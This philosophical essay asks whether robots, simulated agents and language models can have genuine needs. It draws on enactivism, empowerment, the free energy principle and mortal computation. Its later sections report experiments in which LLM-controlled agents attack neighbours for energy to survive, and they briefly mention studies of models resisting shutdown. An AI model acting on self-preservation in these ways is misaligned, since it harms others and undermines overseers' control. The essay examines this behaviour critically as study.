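I is the mutual information, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on the available actions. Suppose a robot can turn left to face a lamp or right to face a wall. If its sensor always distinguishes the two, its empowerment is 1 bit. If the sensor gives the wrong reading a tenth of the time, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits, and if the readings are random, it falls to zero.

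Guckelsberger and Salge argue that an agent with zero empowerment can do nothing to meet its needs for energy and materials, so it cannot recover without help. They therefore treat zero empowerment as the limit of viability. Empowerment is a better guide to viability than battery charge, because switching off a robot always reduces its empowerment to zero but can leave its battery full. Keeping empowerment above zero also preserves the agent's ability to keep it there, which they compare to the way an autopoietic system maintains its own organisation.

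Empowerment also distinguishes better states from worse ones before any harm occurs. An agent on a narrow bridge in a strong wind has less expected influence near the edge, where a gust could end its influence. It can therefore prefer the middle even if it can only be intact or destroyed. In an earlier simulation, agents that maximised empowerment kept themselves going when energy was scarce.

Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that empowerment does not make an agent precarious and that their argument assumes a boundary between agent and world. Calculating empowerment may also require a model that predicts the outcome of each action, although a neural network might learn to approximate empowerment without such a model.

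Their claim that an agent achieves closure by keeping its empowerment above zero is too strong. A robot that avoided corners where it might get stuck would be protecting its empowerment, but its motors and sensors would last just as long in a corner. Empowerment also cannot replace habits in Di Paolo's proposal. If two ways of life leave an agent with equal influence, empowerment gives the agent no reason to keep its current one.

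### Can the free energy principle describe a habit?

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese accept Di Paolo's strategy and look to the free energy principle for mathematics to describe it. The principle holds that any system that preserves its organisation acts to minimise free energy, an upper bound on how improbable its sensory states are for a system of its kind. A fish out of water, for instance, is in a very improbable state for a fish.

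The principle applies to too many systems to identify agents by itself. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can synchronise because each moves the beam, and one can describe each as minimising free energy by "inferring" the other's motion. The three philosophers therefore count a system as an agent only if it chooses between sequences of actions according to the free energy it expects each to produce. Such a system balances actions that bring about preferred sensations against actions that reduce its uncertainty. Tschantz and colleagues simulated a bacterium that learned to swim along chemical gradients in this way.

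Critics doubt that even this version fits living agents. Di Paolo and others argue that organisms change in ways that depend on their history, as when someone learns a skill, while a system that returns to a steady state keeps no trace of how it got there. This would be a serious fault in a theory of habits, since habits come from past behaviour. Aguilera and colleagues add that the mathematics applies only when a system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically, whereas an agent actively regulates the relationship.

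*The Problem of Meaning* answers the point about history by saying that some systems keep approaching stable patterns without settling into one, and that these systems could learn from their past. It answers the point about symmetry by saying that such a general principle may still describe agents approximately. The reply about history is more promising, but the three philosophers know of nobody who has yet built the models it requires. In most existing models, the agent also selects from courses of action listed in advance, whereas an agent with sensorimotor autonomy would have to narrow its options through its own habits.

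## Is a robot whose battery can run flat precarious like an organism?

Battery charge looks like the best candidate for something a present-day machine has at stake. A robot that runs flat can do nothing, including get more power, whereas one that loses a habit can still drive around and form another.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its charge is low seems to have to keep going, as Jonas wrote that an organism does. It has to act because its charge falls for as long as it runs. If it fails to reach the dock, for instance because it gets wedged under a sofa, it stops and cannot restart itself. Under Di Paolo and Thompson's test for closure, the dependence runs in both directions, because the robot has to drive to reach the dock and has to charge in order to drive. The limit also comes from physics rather than from a designer's decision, since a motor needs current to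 run.

### What survives a flat battery

The case against consists of four separate claims:

1. A flat robot keeps its structure. The wheels and circuits stay where the factory put them, and flash memory holds the program and the map of the house without power.
2. The robot's parts do not depend on its running. Use wears out the brushes, so they last longer on a shelf than on the floor. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane break down anyway, and only the bacterium's activity replaces them.
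3. Anyone can restart the robot by carrying it to the dock.
4. It remains the same system while it is off. Froese and Ziemke hold that a robot's identity lies entirely in its current arrangement of matter, which a flat battery does not change. A living being that ceases its operations, they argue, also ceases to be a living being.

They call the robot's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing", and they grant that engineers have good reason to prefer the first. Manufacturers fit lithium-ion battery packs with a circuit that disconnects the cells before deep discharge damages them, so the robot stops while someone can still recharge it.

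Whether a robot with a flat battery is still the same system depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the robot's body, then it is. If the system is the activity of cleaning and recharging, it has ended, and the body is its remains, like an animal's corpse.

An organism's body rots after death because the processes that renewed it have stopped. A robot never renews its own body, so the body does not rot when the robot stops. The battery is a partial exception, since a lithium-ion battery left flat for many months can become unusable. By returning to its dock, the robot protects one of its own parts, but it cannot make a new battery when the old one wears out.

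### Three kinds of fragility

Beer and Di Paolo distinguish three kinds of fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. These differ in which aspects of a system are fixed from the outset and which emerge, and so need upkeep. Beer and Di Paolo illustrate all three with the glider, a pattern in John Conway's Game of Life. The game is a cellular automaton, played out on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off switches on if exactly three are. A glider is an arrangement of five "on" cells that returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

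Systemic fragility concerns the whole. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, explain that a system has it only if its identity emerges from some underlying material into which it can decay. The grid and the rules last whatever happens, but the glider does not. Take one that looks like this:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
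| off | on | off |
| off | off | on |
| on | on | on |

Switching off the live cell in a glider's top row destroys the glider but leaves every cell of the grid in place. Within three steps, the other four live cells turn into a ring of six that never moves.

Processual fragility can be read as the condition in Di Paolo and Thompson's definition that each process stops without the others. A cell in the glider switches on only when earlier changes have left exactly three of its neighbours on. Beer and colleagues mapped 352 such processes and 5,912 dependencies between them. All but 32 belong to the closed network, and those 32 involve "waste" cells that the glider sheds as it moves.

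Thermodynamic fragility most naturally means dependence on a flow of energy and matter. A glider in the Game of Life can illustrate this only by analogy, because the game contains no energy and a glider crosses an empty grid forever with no input. The nearest equivalent is the rule that a cell turns off unless its neighbours keep it on, much as a warm stone cools unless something heats it.

Beer and colleagues also distinguish limits that somebody imposes from limits that arise from a system's own organisation. A modeller imposes a limit by declaring a simulated cell dead when some chemical falls below a chosen level. For the glider, Beer and colleagues derived the limit from the network itself, so it depends on Conway's rules and not on a threshold that a modeller chose. They considered every possible state of the 78 grid cells that cover the glider and two layers of its surroundings. The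 glider survives to the next step in only about one in 790 of the states that contain it.

Nobody imposed the charge at which a robot vacuum cleaner's motors fail, just as nobody imposed the glider's limit. But the glider disintegrates at its limit, while the robot stays intact when its motors fail. The glider does nothing to avoid its limit, however, so this kind of fragility cannot be enough to give something a point of view.

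| | Robot vacuum cleaner | EcoBot-III | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic: can the whole decay into the material it formed from? | No: a factory assembled it, and it stays assembled when it stops | Only the bacteria inside it can | Yes |
| Processual: does each process stop without the others? | Partly: driving and charging need each other, but the motors would run on any suitable supply | Partly: the pumps and the bacteria need each other, but either could manage with a substitute | Yes, though some reactions continue for a time outside the cell |
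| Thermodynamic: does it need a flow of energy and matter to last? | To run, but not to stay intact | The bacteria do, but the pumps and casing do not | Yes, unless it is dormant |

The row on processes is the least clear-cut. Di Paolo and Thompson require a process to stop without its network, even with outside support, and the vacuum cleaner's motors fail this test because they would still run on a laboratory power supply. But biochemists can keep an extract of broken cells making protein for hours by adding fuel and raw materials. Almost any process will continue with enough support, so the result depends on how much support the test allows.

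### When activity rebuilds the structure

The philosopher Kathryn Nave offers a way round this difficulty. In *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), she objects that closure among precarious processes is too weak a definition of autonomy, because it misses how structure and activity depend on each other in an organism. She prefers an account by Montévil, Moreno and Mossio based on closure among constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without the process using it up, as a pipe channels water.

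In a vacuum cleaner, copper windings and gears channel the battery's energy into motion, but the motion does not make new windings. In many bacteria, the membrane holds back protons, and the cell makes ATP by letting them flow through an enzyme in the membrane. The cell uses some of that ATP to build new membrane and enzyme, so the activity rebuilds the structure that directs it. *Modeling non-dual awareness via constraint closure*, which summarises Nave's account, gives membrane potentials and molecular repair as examples of "precarious constraints", which last only as long as the cell works to restore them.

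On a lenient reading of outside support, a robot vacuum cleaner's driving and charging form a closed loop of precarious processes, but nothing in that loop builds anything. Nave argues that a system has its own existence as a goal only if it seeks energy to rebuild constraints that would otherwise "irretrievably disintegrate". The vacuum cleaner doesn't meet this condition because it spends its energy on moving and cleaning. Nave does not expect this to persuade someone who thinks a subject is nothing more than atoms, and enactive theorists still have to defend, as they always have, the step from rebuilding oneself to having a goal.

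The psychologist Mark Bickhard starts from thermodynamics and reaches a result more favourable to the robot. His *Inter- and En- activism* (2016) distinguishes two ways in which a process can be stable. An atom stays as it is until something hits it with enough energy, even if it is sealed off from everything else. A candle flame would go out if sealed off, because it lasts only while something keeps it far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which no energy or matter flows any more. The chemist Ilya Prigogine called structures maintained by a flow of energy or matter "dissipative structures" (*Motility at the origin of life*, 2013).

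Bickhard traces the origin of norms to the difference between things that persist without maintenance, such as atoms, and things that need it, such as flames. Whatever helps keep a flame burning is functional for the flame, whether it comes from the flame itself or from outside. A flame running out of wax has no other way to keep burning, whereas a swimming bacterium can tumble to a new heading when sugar decreases. Bickhard calls a system like the bacterium "recursively self-maintenant", meaning that it maintains its ability to maintain itself as conditions change.

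A robot with a charger combines features of the atom, the flame and the bacterium. Its body resembles the atom, since one could seal it in a box and find it intact years later. Its running resembles the flame. It switches from cleaning to docking when its charge falls, much as the bacterium switches from swimming to tumbling. Bickhard treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so his account allows that docking is functional for the robot's running. It is less clear that docking is functional for the robot itself, because the running it prolongs also wears out the body, whereas in a bacterium keeping the activity going and keeping the body in existence are the same task.

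### Organisms that stop and restart

The fact that anyone can restart a robot with a flat battery may not distinguish it from all organisms, because some organisms can restart too. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss and water, survive drought by curling up and losing nearly all their water. Their metabolism falls too low to measure, but they can walk again within hours of getting wet, even after years of being dry. Some bacteria form spores that survive for decades. Clinics store human embryos at −196 °C, and a few have developed into healthy babies after about thirty years. If being able to restart shows that a robot is not precarious, it seems to show the same about these organisms.

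One could answer, in line with Maturana and Varela, that a dormant organism is not alive. That would make death reversible, and a tardigrade that dries out every summer would die each time. Boden's more lenient view of frozen spores avoids this result. But if the ability to restart is enough for a spore to count as living, the same ability can hardly count against a robot.

Some dormant organisms, such as certain spores in soil, may never stop completely. But ordinary chemistry almost halts at −196 °C, so embryos stored at that temperature are a counterexample. Making precariousness depend on a low level of continuing activity would also fail to distinguish organisms from machines, since a vacuum cleaner on standby has that too.

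Needing help to restart doesn't seem to distinguish robots from organisms, since some of each can restart without it. Rain is enough to revive a dried tardigrade, but a frozen embryo needs a clinic. Some robots have to be carried to a dock, but EcoBot-II restarted itself after every pause, and a solar-powered robot can restart at sunrise.

A more promising reply is that an organism built the structure that survives its dormancy. A bacterium makes the coat of its spore, and a tardigrade makes molecules that protect its cells as they dry, whereas a factory made every part of the robot. This is true, but it makes the distinction depend on who made the parts, so the ability to restart becomes irrelevant. It also makes the distinction depend on the past, whereas Froese and Ziemke present autopoiesis as a test that one can apply to a system without knowing its history. If a chemist assembled a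 perfect copy of a spore, then under this reply it would belong with the robot until it germinated.

The best reply limits the claim to active organisms. Dormancy takes preparation. A spore takes hours to form, many tardigrades die if they dry too fast, and embryologists replace much of an embryo's water with protective chemicals before freezing it. If an unprepared tardigrade's metabolism stopped at room temperature, the animal would start to decay. A robot needs no such preparation, because someone can cut its power at almost any moment and switch it on again a year later.

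This reply also has a drawback, though a tolerable one. It makes precariousness a condition that an organism can enter and leave, so Nave's phrase about irretrievable disintegration applies only to the wet, active animal. An organism might then have no point of view while it is dormant, which few people would find hard to accept of a dried tardigrade. The organism differs from the robot in how long it can stop without preparation and still recover. This is probably a matter of hours for an active cell at body temperature, but it can be years for a vacuum cleaner.

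### Making a robot that has more to lose

An engineer could shorten that time, most easily by keeping everything the robot learns in memory that needs constant power. The working memory of an ordinary computer loses its contents within seconds or minutes of a power cut, so a vacuum cleaner built this way would lose its map of the house and any habits it had formed. Unless someone had saved a copy, recharging the robot would not restore what it had learned, and it would come close to being mortal in Christov-Moore and colleagues' sense.

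"Mortal computation", which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, would make such copies useless. He had in mind cheap analogue hardware in which no two chips behave exactly alike. Each network would learn to exploit the quirks of its own chip, so its settings would be useless on any other. Another network could still learn to imitate its outputs, but nobody could transfer the original. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, develop the idea into a general framework. They contrast it with today's "immortal" software, which anyone can copy to a new machine when the old one fails.

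Both proposals aim to save energy. Ororbia and Friston report that a conventional computer uses nearly 100 times as much power to move data between the processor and a separate memory chip as it does to perform arithmetic on those data. They favour chips that calculate inside the memory, such as a memristor crossbar, a grid of components whose electrical resistances serve as the connection strengths of a neural network.

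Such a chip would be mortal without being precarious. Memristors generally keep their resistance when the power is off, so a robot that used them could run flat, sit unused for a year and still retain what it had learned. It would lose that knowledge only if something destroyed the chip. Similarly, fire can destroy an original painting and nobody can replace it exactly, but the painting does not have to do anything to last.

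Ororbia and Friston ask for more than unique hardware. They hold that a system's intelligent behaviour is inseparable from its persistence in surroundings that could destroy it, and they draw on metabolism, self-repair and the upkeep of a boundary to describe a mortal computer. This part of the proposal is much closer to what enactive theorists want. But it rests on the free energy principle, and Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) find in *Laying down a forking path* that the principle is in tension with autopoiesis and enaction. Nave objects that the principle cannot distinguish a device that regulates itself from an agent that produces itself, so a machine could fit the mathematics and still lack the self-production she thinks matters.

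A body that decays unless the robot rebuilds it would meet her objection more directly. Such a robot might have five parts that it needs for making new parts, each lasting 60 days on average and equally likely to fail on any day. While the robot is working, it replaces each part as it fails. If its battery runs flat, it stops replacing parts, but they continue to fail. The chance that all five still work t days later is e^(−5t/60), which is 56 per cent after a week and 8 per cent after a month. Recharging the robot within a day or two would probably revive it, but after a month this would seldom help, because the robot could no longer make the parts it had lost. No robot works like this today, although xenobots have bodies of roughly this kind because they consist of living cells.

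### Would deliberate fragility count?

A designer could give an ordinary vacuum cleaner only one life by programming it to erase its memory and burn out its circuits when the battery runs flat. The danger would be real even though it was artificial, because the circuits would be just as ruined as if they had failed by themselves. Many animal cells also have an evolved mechanism for destroying themselves.

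Vernon and colleagues describe living systems as both dissipative and delicate. The shortcut of building a robot to self-destruct only makes it more delicate, and its activity still doesn't rebuild anything. Delicacy alone doesn't make the robot like an organism, since nonliving things such as sandcastles are delicate too.

It also matters whether the machine needs its fragility to function. If the designer removed the self-destruct routine, the robot would clean just as well and last longer. The designer could also swap memory that fades without power for flash memory, with no loss to the robot. A bacterium does need its fragility, because it has to break down proteins to reuse their amino acids and to change what it is doing, and its membrane has to stay fluid for it to grow and divide. If its parts were as durable as steel, it could not rebuild itself and would soon be unable to adjust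 or reproduce.

By this standard, the robot that replaces its own decaying parts is a borderline case. If its designer chose short-lived materials only to put the robot at risk, more durable materials would improve it. If the materials had to be soft or reactive for the robot to reshape them, as they are in a cell, it could not make itself without being fragile, and it would matter little that somebody had planned this fragility.

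## How could a real need be told from an imitation of one?

A self-destruct routine would put a robot in real danger without giving it an organism's reason to avoid that danger. Language models raise the opposite problem, because they can describe a need when nothing is in danger. A language model is a program that learns to continue text from an enormous amount of human writing. Much of that writing is about people who are hungry, frightened or dying, so a model can write a starving sailor's diary even though it needs no food.

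A language model's words are weak evidence of a need. Suppose we are 10 per cent confident that a dog is in pain, and that it whimpers 95 per cent of the time when in pain and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. Hearing a whimper should raise our confidence to 68 per cent. Now suppose a language model would write about distress 95 per cent of the time if it had a need and 90 per cent of the time if it had none. Reading such text should raise our confidence only from 10 to 10.5 per cent, however moving the text is. These figures are invented. A model's choices of action are hard to interpret for the same reason, since the human writing it learned from also describes what people do when their lives are at risk.

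### A robot that could not recharge

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could run a small wheeled robot. The model received camera pictures and maps and chose one action at a time, such as driving a set distance or returning to the dock. Each model had five attempts at each of six tasks based on delivering butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts, while people using the same controls averaged 95 per cent.

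The distressed text appeared earlier, while the researchers were still developing the test. The robot's battery was running down and its charging dock had malfunctioned. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.5 repeatedly received the same instruction to redock. At first it reported each failure and suggested that someone check the dock. After more than twenty attempts, it was writing mock error messages, a therapist's notes on the robot's "docking anxiety" and a musical about the search for the dock.

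The researchers observed pages of strange text, which they interpreted as a "meltdown" by a model in a "desperate situation". The log gives some reason to doubt this interpretation. The model reported a battery level of 19 per cent after the second failure and the same level, voltage and current more than twenty attempts later, so the reported shortage had not worsened as the failures mounted. A program trained to continue text may simply have continued an escalating joke, using familiar material such as a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

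The battery also powered only the robot, while the model ran on servers elsewhere and could have kept producing text after the robot stopped. Sharrock and colleagues could not recreate the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure, but wrote nothing as dramatic.

### Agents that run out of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used language models to control agents in a simulated world, a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving uses two units of energy, staying still uses one, and food supplies 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also reproduce, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

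In the harshest test, two neighbouring agents started with 20 units each and no food, so an agent that stayed still would last only about 20 steps. In another test, an agent was told to fetch treasure from the north. The path was either safe or blocked by poison, which the agent was told would soon kill it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked their neighbour or obeyed the order to fetch the treasure.

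| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

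Masumori and Ikegami infer that models pick up survival-oriented reasoning from human writing, which is plausible. They also call the attacks evidence of "genuine survival instincts", although they later leave open whether the models form goals or only match patterns. The results do not suggest a single instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always obeyed the order to cross the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross it, but it never attacked, and it gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials.

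Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model treated the original version as a real threat. But the agents had the same energy and faced the same death in both versions, so the behaviour depended on how the instructions described the situation. The evidence for this effect is weak. The published figures fit six trials per condition, which would mean five attacks without the sentence and one with it, and a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

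Refusing to cross the poison doesn't necessarily show an interest in living either. An agent whose only aim was the treasure would also have a reason to hesitate, because it couldn't fetch the treasure if it died. The three models that always obeyed got about 7 squares north on the poisoned route, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one, presumably because the poison killed their agents.

The instructions encouraged talk of survival by giving each agent's age as "steps survived" and asking for its "thoughts and feelings". A useful control would keep the rules but rename energy "points" and death "removal from the list", much as one could swap the labels on the Nao's hunger and thirst. The researchers tried softer words for killing, with similar results, but kept the words for energy and death. Studies that find language models resisting shutdown also leave open whether the wording produces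 the behaviour.

### Words that affect a simulated body

In the Butter-Bench incident, the battery's charge did not affect the model's ability to produce text, and the musical did not recharge the battery. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built a simulated agent, the Embodied Mortal Agent, whose utterances do affect its body. It starts with 350 health points, which can only fall, and its life ends when they run out.

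In each round, a scripted partner makes a request. The agent can stay silent, refuse but appeal for protection, answer and appeal, or answer and ask for protection in return. Unless it stays silent, the partner then decides whether to protect it from that round's wear. At full health, the wear costs about 4 points, an appeal without an answer costs 0.25, and either kind of answer costs 1.75. If the partner gives protection with probability p, the expected costs are:

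- silence: 4
- refusing and appealing: 0.25 + 4(1 − p)
- answering and asking for protection: 1.75 + 4(1 − p).

Answering is therefore better than silence only if p is above about 0.44, and better than a bare appeal only if it raises the chance of protection by more than 0.375. The agent learns these chances from its own encounters and favours the act it expects to give it the longest remaining life, using a version of homeostatic reward.

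Some agents had partners who responded best to an appeal if it followed a polite request, and to an exchange if it followed a businesslike one. Others had partners with the opposite preferences and learned the opposite habits. After 60 rounds, agents that used what they had learned about partners and styles of request survived about 1.5 rounds longer than versions that ignored it, a gain of 5 to 6 per cent.

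The researchers also tested two versions in which damage did not last. They restored the agent's health after every round in one and kept it constant in the other. Agents in both versions still used language to win protection, but this had no effect on their health in the next round. That result follows from the design, because restoring the agent's health erases any difference that protection made. The researchers had also replaced the aim of a longer life with an outside score, so the experiment cannot show that an agent would lose interest in protection without that change.

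This agent chooses among four acts by their consequences rather than copying human pleas as the language models do, and a separate routine supplies fixed wording. But Chen and Chen wrote that wording, set the rules for damage and gave the agent the aim of living longer. They also started several continuations of the same life from one saved state, which nobody can do with an animal. They do not claim that the agent produces itself. A physical body with lasting damage, longer conversations and a formal study of how people treat such an agent remain proposals.

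### Can a simulated need be a need?

The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. One can argue similarly that a simulated need is not a need. When a simulated agent starves, a number passes a limit and the program removes the agent, but nothing physically disintegrates. On the enactive view, an organism needs energy because it would disintegrate without it, and making a simulation more detailed does not create that danger. This view allows that something artificial could have needs, such as a cell built from scratch by chemists.

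In *Strange (mental) machines. About computation, protocognition and Artificial Life*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands press enactive theorists to explain how a simple organism evaluates anything. If a physical change in a bacterium evaluates sugar as good, something has to give that change its meaning. If that something is another evaluation, it requires another physical change, whose meaning also has to be explained, and so on without end. If a blind mechanism is enough, it is unclear why the process should be called an evaluation.

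This difficulty encourages the rival view that the right organisation is enough, whatever the material. An organism needs some mechanism to respond reliably, and Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues argue that any such mechanism can be described as a computation. They also point out that chemical reactions can carry out computations outside living things. They propose the word "protocognition" for the intelligent behaviour of self-maintaining systems that are not alive and have no mind, such as some patterns in the Game of Life. In their view, protocognition came before life and made it possible.

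However, something can be described as a computation without being a computer. An engineer could write a program that describes a Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with spinning weights, but the governor itself runs no program. The paper uses "cognition" only for living things, takes no position on whether simple organisms have minds, and leaves open the possibility that life includes processes no algorithm can capture. It therefore supports looking for the mechanisms of life in other materials, but not the claim that a program has needs.

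Someone who thinks organisation is enough for a real need has to say whether that organisation must be physical. If a program can have it, they need to explain why removing an agent from a simulation is bad for the agent. If it must be physical, as in a steel machine that keeps rebuilding its own parts, they agree with much of the enactive view and differ mainly over which materials could work.

The biologist Michael Levin, who helped to create xenobots, treats "machine" and "living thing" as proposals for how to deal with a system in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*. He rejects the assumption that one of these descriptions must be the true one. People rewire a clock, reset a thermostat and train a dog, and experiments can show which method works on a new system. Treating a body as a machine works for an orthopaedic surgeon but not for a psychotherapist. Levin accepts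 that most of today's machines lack the architecture of life, though he expects such claims to go out of date quickly.

This approach works well for predicting behaviour. Asking what a panicking character in a comedy would say next might have helped to predict Claude's text, while fixing the robot required someone to examine the dock. But the approach does not tell us whether a flat battery would be bad for the robot or the model. Levin thinks questions about what a system really is are unsolvable if they demand a sharp line. Even so, whether a bacterium falls apart without food does not depend on how anyone chooses to deal with it, and experiments can directly test whether a system needs something in this way.

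### Tests that look behind behaviour

An experimenter could test for a real need by removing the regulator and seeing what decays. A disconnected thermostat or a vacuum cleaner without its docking routine stays intact, but a bacterium that can no longer make ATP eventually breaks down, including the parts that did the regulating. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, deleting the energy rule would leave the language models unchanged.

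This test would miss the needs of a dried tardigrade, which can last for years without any regulation. It could also imply that a nuclear reactor has needs, which few people would accept. If the reactor's cooling controls fail, it can melt and destroy the controls too, but that hardly shows that it had an interest in staying cool.

Another test is to change a system's limits and see whether it resists. A robot vacuum cleaner that normally returns to its dock at 20 per cent charge would accept a new setting of 1 per cent and strand itself. An underfed animal becomes hungrier and searches harder for food. But organisms also accept some new targets. During a fever, the body shivers to reach a higher temperature than usual. In experiments in the 1960s, some rats neglected food to press a lever that stimulated their brains, and starved. Resistance is also easy to imitate, since a programmer can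 make a robot restore its old settings, and a language model can write an eloquent objection.

A test based on what produces a system's regulating parts is harder to fool with words. A bacterium makes its own pumps, whereas Claude's vocabulary of distress came from human writing and Anthropic's training. The Embodied Mortal Agent formed its own expectations about its partners, but researchers supplied its body and its way of learning.

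If we applied this test to one part at a time, however, it would wrongly class as an imitation the need of a diabetic person whose glucose is regulated by a factory-made insulin pump. The person's need is real even though someone else made the pump, so we have to ask what maintains the whole system. The test also assumes that self-production makes a need real, but an automated factory that rebuilt all its own machinery might pass without anything mattering to it.

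### Self-concern

*Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) combines several of these ideas in the term "self-concern", which means a system's tendency to respond to disturbances by bringing about states in which it can go on maintaining itself. A robot that recognises threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten lacks self-concern. A system with self-concern must track its own physical states and compare them with the states it needs to be in, but it doesn't need beliefs or self-awareness.

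Sims identifies three features that self-concern requires in living things. An organism obtains energy through its own activity and uses it to produce itself and defend its boundary. The parts of its body that meet the outside world carry information about both the world and the organism's condition. Its parts also share a fate to some degree, so what harms one tends to harm the others.

The model in Butter-Bench clearly did not share the robot's fate. The robot could have run out of battery or fallen down the stairs without harming the model that was writing about its distress. The Embodied Mortal Agent comes closer to a shared fate, because it stops making decisions when its health runs out, but the computer and the saved copies survive.

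Without the three features, the definition of self-concern is too broad. A vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock would meet it, because it tracks its charge, compares it with a stored value and acts so that it can keep working. The requirement of self-production excludes the vacuum cleaner, but Sims requires only that machines have processes functionally similar to those of living things. This leaves open how similar the processes must be, and whether a robot that replaces its worn parts with factory-made spares is producing itself.
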